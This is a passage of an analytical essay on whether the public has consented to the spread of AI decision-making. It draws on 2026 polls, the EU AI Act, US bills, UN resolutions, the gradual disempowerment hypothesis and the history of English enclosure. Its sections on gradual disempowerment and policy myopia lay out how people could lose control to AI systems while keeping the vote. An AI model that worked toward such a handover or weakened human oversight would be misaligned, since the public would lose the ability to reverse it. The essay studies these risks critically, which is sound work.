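The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

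Quinnipiac University asked adults nationwide how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many respondents were therefore more worried about other people than about autonomous AI, and a handover to AI might even look to them like protection from those people.

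Neither poll asked about the combined outcome directly. The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer when it asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the results:

- 68% want humans to make all major decisions;
- 67% view a future run by AI negatively;
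- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI;
- 65% oppose a world without work, while 20% welcome it and 15% are unsure;
- 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

These answers support Lovely's prediction that people wouldn't vote for a handover if they had the chance, at least in the United States. They also weaken Davis's presumption, because if about two thirds of Americans want humans to make all major decisions, it isn't reasonable to presume that a typical American user has agreed to the opposite.

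But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and people in other countries are often more enthusiastic about AI. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. RealClearPolling reports that in early 2026, 63% of American adults agreed with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans thought AI's effect on society today was negative and 10% positive, while most called it mixed. Neither excitement in Asia nor American polls can establish whether people worldwide accept or reject AI's growing role.

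### How much depends on the question

In the Blue Rose poll, 58% chose the stop button, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 47% chose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The samples differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the choices offered, since people who want AI to slow down may choose to stop it if slowing down isn't an option.

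The wording of poll questions also matters. A person who puts the danger at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, both well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

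Offering a middle option can also change a survey's results. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Without the third answer, many of that 37% would have had to choose one of the other two.

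Opinion about the pace of AI seems more stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% answered "too quickly", 19% said the pace was right, 2% answered "too slowly" and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC's later results show almost the same share saying AI is moving too fast, so Pew's unsure group seems to come from people who would otherwise say the pace is right or too slow.

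ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because its last slide said it was looking for messages that increase support for Democrats. That doesn't show that Blue Rose's November survey is wrong, but a similar result from a pollster with no political clients would be stronger evidence. In another Blue Rose survey, 12,000 people said what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they want the gains shared broadly and equally. People can say how they would share the gains of such a world and still oppose it, so a politician could give quite different impressions depending on which survey they quoted.

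Some respondents may have had no opinion until someone asked. In an experiment around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion, though no such law existed. Few people have thought much about living under superintelligent AI. The Blue Rose questions, as Teslo reports them, also don't mention what people might give up by keeping every major decision for themselves. Support for doing so could fall if respondents were told that AI would make half as many mistakes in surgery. But it might not, since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

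### Using what you fear

Many people use AI and worry about it at the same time. In November 2025, 62% of adults used AI at least occasionally in everyday life, according to NORC. If use hasn't fallen since, at least 26% of adults both use AI and think it is developing too fast, because the 62% who use it and the 64% who think it is developing too fast add up to 126%. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% used AI for research, up from 37% in its earlier poll, while views of AI had soured.

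However, the people who worry about AI are partly different from those who use it. In a March poll, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The share was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Perhaps experience reassures people, or perhaps those who dislike AI avoid it. If experience reassures them, the defender's case is slightly stronger, since opposition might fade as more people try AI, but later approval still isn't permission for what happened before.

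People can sincerely fear AI and still use it. Maya's sums explain how she can pay for a chatbot while hoping that people keep control, just as someone can drive to work and support a tax on petrol. The defender is right that respondents give up nothing by saying they are worried. But using AI doesn't show how worried someone is either, because no user can keep people in charge by cancelling a subscription.

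Even a better-worded poll would record attitudes, not acts of consent. Simmons separates consent as an attitude, meaning approval, from consent as an act that gives someone a right. A patient who signs the form consents to an operation even if she dreads it, and wanting the operation isn't enough without the signature. The 68% who want humans to make all major decisions expressed an attitude, and they didn't forbid any organisation to delegate. Nor would they have authorised a handover if they had wanted the opposite, because nobody had asked them to decide anything.

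## Have legislatures or international bodies decided the matter?

If a collective body had already decided for Maya, Tom and Ruth, nobody would need to ask each of them. Legislatures and international bodies have written a good deal about AI, so we can check whether any of them approved the combined outcome.

| | Who decided | Whom it binds | What it does | Did it decide how much control people keep overall? |
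|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, amended in 2026 | The European Parliament and member governments | Organisations that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign ones | Bans some uses, sets conditions for others, leaves the rest alone | No |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones | No, though one comes close for AI development |
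| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nearly all the world's governments | Nobody, since they are recommendations | Encourage safe civilian AI and lawful military AI | No |
| The Secretary-General's call | António Guterres | Nobody | Asks for a global framework on AI risks within a year | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | The signers, by promise only | Promises outside testing and shared alerts | No |

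### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most serious candidate for such a decision, because it is binding and an elected parliament passed it. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member governments followed in May. The law firm Cooley notes that it applies to organisations anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with some exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. It allows "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, under conditions such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the remaining uses, which pose little or no risk, as unregulated. The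 Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

If the county were in the EU, the bank's loan software would count as high-risk under the AI Act, and the housing and surgery systems very probably would too. Each organisation would have to meet the conditions for its own system. If all three did, the Act would require nothing more, even though software now decides on surgery, credit and housing in the same county.

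A defender of the Act could answer that if somebody can understand and overrule each high-risk system, people keep some control everywhere and nobody needs to count the total. This answer is good but incomplete, because the Act doesn't specify how often overseers should disagree with the software. An overseer who accepts nearly everything has the same effect as the officer who accepts nearly every proposed target.

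The Act's stated purpose also favours delegation. Its first article includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* adds the aim of positioning Europe to lead globally. So European legislators chose more AI, on conditions, but they didn't decide how far delegation should eventually go.

They had another chance to consider the whole in 2026, when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments kept the risk-based approach and mainly moved deadlines. Most rules for high-risk AI now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such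 as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

The delay came partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls that the changes were discussed in terms of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness, and thinks they are more cosmetic than real. She objects that the Act regulates too much, so she isn't asking for a vote on the combined outcome either. Meanwhile, organisations can delegate high-risk decisions for another year or more before those conditions apply.

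### Three proposals in Washington

Congress has passed no comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three proposals have since become the main ones for frontier AI (the most capable models), and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

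Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. It started in July as a bill with Republican sponsors that would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model.

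The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

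One part of the draft comes closer to addressing the combined outcome than anything in the EU's Act. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On that reading, officials could decide that people must keep a certain share of one important activity, a decision no agency is now responsible for making. But the power would cover only companies that develop AI, so the county's hospital, bank and housing office could go on delegating to models that had passed every test.

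### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN General Assembly comes closest to representing everyone, since almost every state has a seat. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" civilian AI without a vote. It urged governments to use AI for development and to avoid systems that can't operate in line with human rights law. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In that resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

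The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so no state has to follow them. One resolution covers civilian AI and another covers military AI, so neither considers an army's delegations together with a health service's. A third, in August 2025, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, both limited to civilian AI. The panel could report on how much people still decide, but it has no authority to approve or reject the result.

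Unlike resolutions, treaties can bind the states that join them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. That duty would apply more easily to a plot to rig an election than to a hundred separate, lawful purchases of software.

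On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He can't adopt one on their behalf. If governments take up his call, they could consider the combined outcome of separately approved delegations to AI, or only accidents and misuse.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, involves fewer parties. According to The Next Web, the signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Ten of the sixteen signers are companies, which have no authority to consent on the public's behalf.

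### The argument from representation

A defender can accept that none of these texts addresses the whole question and still hold that elected governments have answered it. The United States offers the best evidence. One purpose of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in 2021, is to prepare workers for the integration of AI "across all sectors of the economy and society". The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. Voters could read that promise before they elected Donald Trump, and he kept it.

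His administration has promoted AI openly since then. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that he had ordered the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "Artificial Intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled an accord with the industry the same day, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government also buys AI for its agencies and armed forces. Americans who dislike these policies can vote for other candidates, and voters recently gave Democrats control of Congress from January.

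In June the administration asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It has since formed a "Super Intelligence Force", which the president announced after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

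The usual reply is that nobody votes on AI alone. Suppose five voters each choose the party that agrees with them on most of three issues:

| | Tax | Health | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Voter 2 | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Voter 3 | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Voter 4 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Voter 5 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Result | Blue, 3–2 | Blue, 3–2 | Blue, 3–2 | Red, 3–2 |

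A party can win an election even when most voters prefer its opponent's policy on every issue, including AI. Political scientists call this the *Ostrogorski paradox*. A party's victory therefore doesn't prove that voters support its AI policy.

That doesn't refute the defender's position, because representatives don't need majority support for everything they do. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owed them his own judgement as well as his hard work. Britain's parliament used its judgement when it abolished hanging even though most of the public wanted to keep it.

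But if representatives' judgement is what makes a decision rightful, they must have judged the matter, as Parliament did when it debated and voted on hanging. The 2021 Act was part of a defence bill more than a thousand pages long, and its purpose clause is about preparing workers, not about how many decisions people should keep. A decision to order software for an agency is narrower still. The record shows elected officials repeatedly choosing more AI, for reasons such as growth, security and savings, without deciding how far it should go.

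When it interprets statutes, the US Supreme Court is wary of inferring, as a defender might here, that Congress agreed to something by leaving it alone. In a 1990 pension case, it held that congressional inaction lacks "persuasive significance" because several explanations usually fit equally well. If eleven bills stall before reaching the floor, members could be content, divided or busy. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation when he asks whether Congress is "asleep at the wheel".

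Congress could not have decided for everyone either. The United States and the European Union together have about 790 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Even if both legislatures had voted on the combined outcome, about nine in ten people would have had no part in electing either one. Some of them would still feel the effects, because American companies sell AI almost everywhere and American weapons are used far from the United States.

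The rest of the argument is still important. Legislatures have kept the authority to restrict delegation, and an arrangement that voters can undo needs less approval in advance than one they can't. So a lot depends on whether voters will still be able to undo these delegations.

### How people could keep the vote and lose influence

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their participation. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues that gave it the name makes six claims:

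1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
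5. Trouble spreads between systems, for instance when a company uses its profits to influence the law.
6. If all of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and consumers can spend mainly because they earn. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. A company makes coffee for people because they have wages to buy it with. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, companies have less reason to make what most people want.

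States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they have often granted schooling and political rights partly for that reason. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. Even dictators need people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI to a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention.

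A government's incentives could change while the constitution stays the same. Suppose a government collects 80 in taxes from people's work and 20 from AI companies. A policy that cut revenue from work by a quarter and raised revenue from AI companies by a tenth would lose it 20 and gain it 2, leaving it 18 worse off. If the shares were reversed, the same policy would lose it 5 and gain it 8, leaving it 3 better off, and a finance minister who had defended workers for the sake of the budget would have a reason to stop.

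The workers in this example can still vote the government out. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep that power formally but to have less influence through it. Politicians may rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law requires. Citizens may find the resulting laws too complicated to criticise, and police with good AI may be able to prevent protests before they start.

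Fixing one system can also increase the burden on another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and is still one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in a 2011 study that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian, although other political scientists disagree. Pensioners are also difficult for the theory to explain, because most do no paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. However, pensioners have support from younger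 workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and a whole population without work would not have that support.

### When debate starts to look like a cost

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could bring this about while behaving sensibly. The scenario is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Information systems draw attention to vivid crises and away from slow problems. Under constant pressure, officials come to see human debate as too slow compared with software that answers at once, so they bypass it. Each time they do, people get less practice and experts leave, so the next debate is slower and worse, and bypassing it looks even more reasonable. Elections continue, but representatives mostly ratify what the software recommends.

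Criminal justice in the United States has changed in a similar way without AI. Everyone accused of a serious crime has the right to a jury, but jury trials are slow. Prosecutors offer lighter sentences to defendants who plead guilty, and most accept. Only about 2% of federal defendants now go to trial. The Supreme Court remarked in 2012 that criminal justice had become "a system of pleas, not a system of trials". Nobody abolished the jury, and a judge approved each plea. Defendants can still insist on a trial, and enough lawyers know how to conduct one, so disuse hasn't made the change irreversible.

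In Sahoo's simulations, giving people ways to contest decisions delays the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but doesn't prevent it. Those dates depend on the assumed rate of skill decay, so they aren't forecasts. The proposed remedy is to protect some inefficiency on purpose, with budgets that can't be diverted during a crisis and a rule that people must deliberate on certain decisions themselves. A legislature could adopt such a rule now, while it still has members and staff who are used to deliberating.

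### Is the mechanism missing something?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows them down. People who lose their jobs organise, parties compete for their votes, and rules follow. Countries with different institutions will also move at different speeds, so they are unlikely to all slide together. Jedlička expects open conflict between groups that live off AI and groups it has pushed aside.

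This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, but chiefly to explain why AI might suppress them. However, Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, not that they win. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, as did farm labourers in the 1830s, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived.

Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or from treating its output as a writer's work. They won because the studios still needed them. If software could have written scripts to the same standard, the studios could have waited out the strike. The most successful example of resistance therefore supports the claim that influence depends on being needed, and suggests that people should use that influence before they lose it.

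Other critics object to the starting point, arguing that if states and markets already neglect most people, there is no healthy arrangement for AI to break. They can cite Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with rich people or organised interests, the majority usually lost. A later reanalysis was less worrying. It found that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about nine in ten questions, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

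Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present systems are "fairly" aligned with what people want, and they don't say how they measured it. If the systems are less aligned than that, people would have less to lose but also weaker tools for correcting the drift. It might also mean that the public never really had some of the control that is passing to AI.

Control might also pass to other people instead of to AI. Shareholders often understand little of what their companies do, yet the companies still pay them. Similarly, if AI systems stay obedient, their owners might gain enormously while everyone else loses influence. Voters who don't own these systems might not find that combined outcome much easier to reverse than a handover to AI.

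### The resistance of 2026

The spread of AI seems to be meeting political opposition in the United States in 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. The main bills no longer try to override state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Politicians in both parties now treat AI as an issue for the 2028 presidential election.

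This is the corrective feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios lack. But it has mostly formed around safety, national security and jobs, and a politician can promise to stop dangerous models without addressing who should allocate flats. There are also signs of feedback in the opposite direction. Hashim and colleagues note a forecast that spending on AI in the 2028 campaign will far exceed midterm spending, and some of that money will come from companies that profit from delegation.

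The timing of legislation may matter as much as the votes on it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Congress can act faster in an emergency, but people seldom all agree that a gradual change has become one.

One bill deals directly with the ability to reverse course. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That would help if a model became dangerous, but it would be less useful to a county that wanted to take back decisions it had delegated, because switching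 off the housing software doesn't bring back the caseworkers. The county would have to keep some of them on or train new ones in advance, and none of the three main proposals in Congress would require that.

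## Why require consent for AI when nobody voted for industrialisation?

No legislature voted for the Industrial Revolution. Farming, printing and the internet also spread through many separate decisions, and few people would want to undo any of them. If that was acceptable, it is hard to see why the county should need a vote before software decides on surgery, credit and housing. This objection appeals to precedent, because every earlier technology would have failed the test that critics now set for AI. It doesn't rely on Nozick's principle about just steps.

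Amodei has given critics a similar answer. Before interviewing him, Oprah Winfrey asked Claude for the most pressing question she could put to him. Claude suggested asking how he could justify "to the rest of us who didn't get a vote" racing to build something that might cause human extinction. In The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact*, Amodei replied by comparing AI to fire, steam engines and factories. He said the Industrial Revolution was worth doing even though it led to deadlier weapons. He added that because many companies are building AI, "you can't stop the train", but you can steer it.

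That answer combines two claims, that the change is worth having and that nobody can prevent it. Amodei himself weakened the second when he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "We need to slow down." Saying so makes sense only if somebody can control the pace of the change.

### The price of asking first

Requiring consent gives power to whoever can withhold it, and those people may have a business to protect. An English law of 1552 banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Two and a half centuries later, cloth finishers were still asking Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. If the finishers had held a veto, everyone else would have kept paying more for cloth.

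Nobody voted to do without AI either. The county's residents never chose to have loan officers and caseworkers decide their affairs, so treating that arrangement as the default favours it only because it came first.

Delaying AI could also harm people who never consented to the delay. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei hopes AI can speed up medical progress tenfold, which would fit a century's advances into five or ten years. Fortune (2025) reports that his urgency stems from the death of his father, whose illness became far more treatable a few years later. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year worldwide. If AI eventually prevented one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths.

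How much of this loss a vote would cause depends on what has to wait for it. A laboratory can use AI to design cancer drugs while the county is still debating who should allocate its flats. Sometimes, though, a vote can put AI's benefits at risk. The hospital's system makes fewer mistakes than its staff did, so residents who insist on human decisions there are accepting some avoidable deaths, and they should know that when they vote.

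The usual list of precedents also leaves out changes that went badly. Asbestos and leaded petrol spread without a collective vote, and governments then spent decades getting rid of them. Even farming looks less attractive for the people who took it up, since skeletons suggest many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. The descendants who are glad of the change didn't suffer those effects.

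People do sometimes vote on technology. In 1978 Austrians rejected nuclear power by 50.5% to 49.5%, and a finished power station at Zwentendorf never opened. A coal-fired plant nearby took its place, so the vote kept out nuclear power but led to pollution from burning coal.

### How Parliament enclosed the commons

The enclosure of English common land is a useful precedent because it happened through thousands of separate approvals, and records of them survive. In much of England before enclosure, a farmer's land lay in strips scattered across a few very large open fields. Villagers could graze animals there after the harvest and use the common pasture and woodland. Many also cut turf or gorse for fuel. Enclosure replaced the strips with compact private farms and ended the shared rights.

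Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, including 3,828 from 1750 to 1819, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. The Acts covered some 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England, according to UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land*.

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how Parliament allowed a whole parish to be enclosed without every landowner's agreement. Previously, a single smallholder could block it. Under the parliamentary process, supporters drafted a bill and posted notice of it on the church door for three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament a list of the parish's landowners, with the value of each one's land and whether he was for, against or neutral. A committee of MPs checked the bill against Parliament's rules before the vote. If it passed, commissioners (usually three)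 heard claims and divided up the land. In Kingston Deverill this last stage took three years.

Parliament had no official threshold for consent, but it usually expected the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land *by value* to agree, and it sometimes accepted less. Suppose a squire owns 60% of a parish, the vicar 12% and a large farmer 8%. Twenty smallholders own 1% each, and thirty landless families keep a cow on the common. If the first three owners sign, they have 80% and the bill can go ahead, even if the other fifty households all object. UK Parliament's *Inclosure Act 1836*, a general law, required the consent of two thirds of owners "in Number and Value". Under that rule, 16 of the 23 owners would have had to agree, but the landless families would still not have been counted.

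They couldn't complain to their MP with much effect either, since fewer than one person in ten had the vote. *Enclosing the English Commons* (Harris, 2022) adds that landless people received no compensation. Smallholders received land, but often too little to farm, and they had to pay their share of the surveying, fencing and new roads. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost at least £12 an acre, or £240 for a 20-acre farm. That was nearly five years of the farm's income, and many smallholders sold up.

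### What historians dispute

Nearly everyone accepts that enclosure changed farming, but estimates of the gain vary widely. Robert Allen found that enclosed villages grew only 1.9% more wheat per acre than open ones, while Michael Turner put the difference at about 25%. Such comparisons are unreliable because villages that had already enclosed some land privately had less to gain from an Act. Heldring and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing similar villages whose petitions had gone by chance to more or less favourable groups of MPs. Where an Act depended on which group considered the petition, it raised wheat yields by 45%. The average effect across all parishes would be about a quarter of that, or roughly 10%.

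They also found that land ownership became much more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything), rose by 0.22 in those parishes.

People have long argued over whether enclosure was theft. Karl Marx called it robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "a plain enough case of class robbery" that property owners carried out under rules they had written. Harris describes corruption as endemic and cites Viscount Bolingbroke, who wanted to enclose King's Sedgemoor to pay his gambling debts and seems to have had a friend chairing the committee. According to Heldring and colleagues, most scholars now think there was little corruption. But Thompson's charge doesn't depend on corruption, because he objected to the rules themselves.

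Historians also disagree about how much labourers had to lose from enclosure. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) examines ten villages in the south and east Midlands and finds that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure. Other historians think many poor families relied on the commons by custom, whether or not they had a legal right to, and customary use leaves fewer records.

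### Does the precedent fit?

Enclosure closely resembles the county's case in some ways. Each parish decided about its own land through a procedure Parliament recognised, and together the decisions transformed the countryside. People who relied on the old arrangement but owned no part of it had no say. Ruth is like a cottager who gathered fuel on the common. She could once put her case to a caseworker, but she never had a legal right to one, so the housing office owes her nothing when the caseworker goes.

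The case also gives defenders of AI an argument. If enclosure had continued to need every landowner's agreement, much of the extra wheat would never have been grown, at a time when the population was rising fast. But Parliament still required some agreement when it dropped unanimity. It chose the threshold and whose agreement counted, and with different choices it could have kept a good part of the gain and treated the cottagers better.

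Enclosure differs from AI delegation because a single legislature, Parliament, passed every enclosure Act. Parliament never voted on enclosing a fifth of England, but it had authority over all of it, and could have added up the acres and stopped at any time. It also knew that more enclosure was likely, because from 1793 a Board of Agriculture was urging it as national policy. No single body has that authority or overview for AI, because hospitals, banks and armies in many countries approve its use under different laws. Enclosure therefore had more collective approval than AI delegation has now, and people still dispute its legitimacy 200 years later, largely because so few of those affected could vote.

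It also moved land from some people to others, and the descendants of those who lost it could still fight back. In 1874 a court ruled that landowners had unlawfully enclosed thousands of acres of Epping Forest, and four years later Parliament secured the forest for the public. Most farm labourers got the vote in 1884.

### Four ways AI might be different

Anyone who wants consent for AI but not for the steam engine has to point to a relevant difference, and the obvious candidate is speed. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament created its factory inspectors in 1833. Children in the mills waited shamefully long for that protection, but factories were still recognisably the same kind of place when the inspectors arrived. Claude's role in Anthropic's research, by contrast, changed a great deal within six months. CBS News reports that Amodei expects AI's effect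 on jobs to be "faster than what we've seen with previous technology". Faster change gives people less time to notice a bad combined outcome and respond. But smartphones also spread fast without anyone demanding a referendum, and speed alone is a reason to slow down or watch more closely rather than to require consent.

*Global reach* matters mainly because countries that all adopt AI at once have no earlier adopter to learn from. When Britain industrialised, other countries could look at the results before copying them. In the 1870s Japan's government sent leading ministers round the world for nearly two years to study industrialised countries. Industrialisation eventually affected every country too, through the climate if nothing else, but global warming is a weak argument for leaving combined outcomes alone.

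*Difficulty of reversal* sets AI apart less than its critics tend to assume. Nobody could now reverse industrialisation, since around half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. England never went back to open fields after enclosure. If irreversibility were enough to require a vote, most of the changes on the defender's list would have needed one.

The most important difference, if it is real, is that people can lose the capacity to reconsider. A weaver who lost his living to a power loom could still read a newspaper, join a union and judge whether the new order was fair. Printing and factory towns made some of that easier. AI can take over the judging as well, which is part of why Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even while they keep the vote. Amodei acknowledged a version of this risk on The Oprah Podcast, when Winfrey wondered whether people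 would still need to think. He said people could "surrender" their thought to AI, or use it like an angel on the shoulder that helps them live better.

People have worried about losing capacities to technology before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Perhaps it did, but it also let them check what they had agreed to. AI could similarly help the county's residents understand decisions that used to be beyond them. The loss of capacity from AI is still a prediction, and it doesn't apply to an accountant who automates her invoices. The possibility of that loss is a reason to treat the combined outcome differently from earlier technologies, but not a reason to require a vote on every use of AI.

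### Too early to know, too late to change

Timing also makes a vote difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. One of his examples was a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads.

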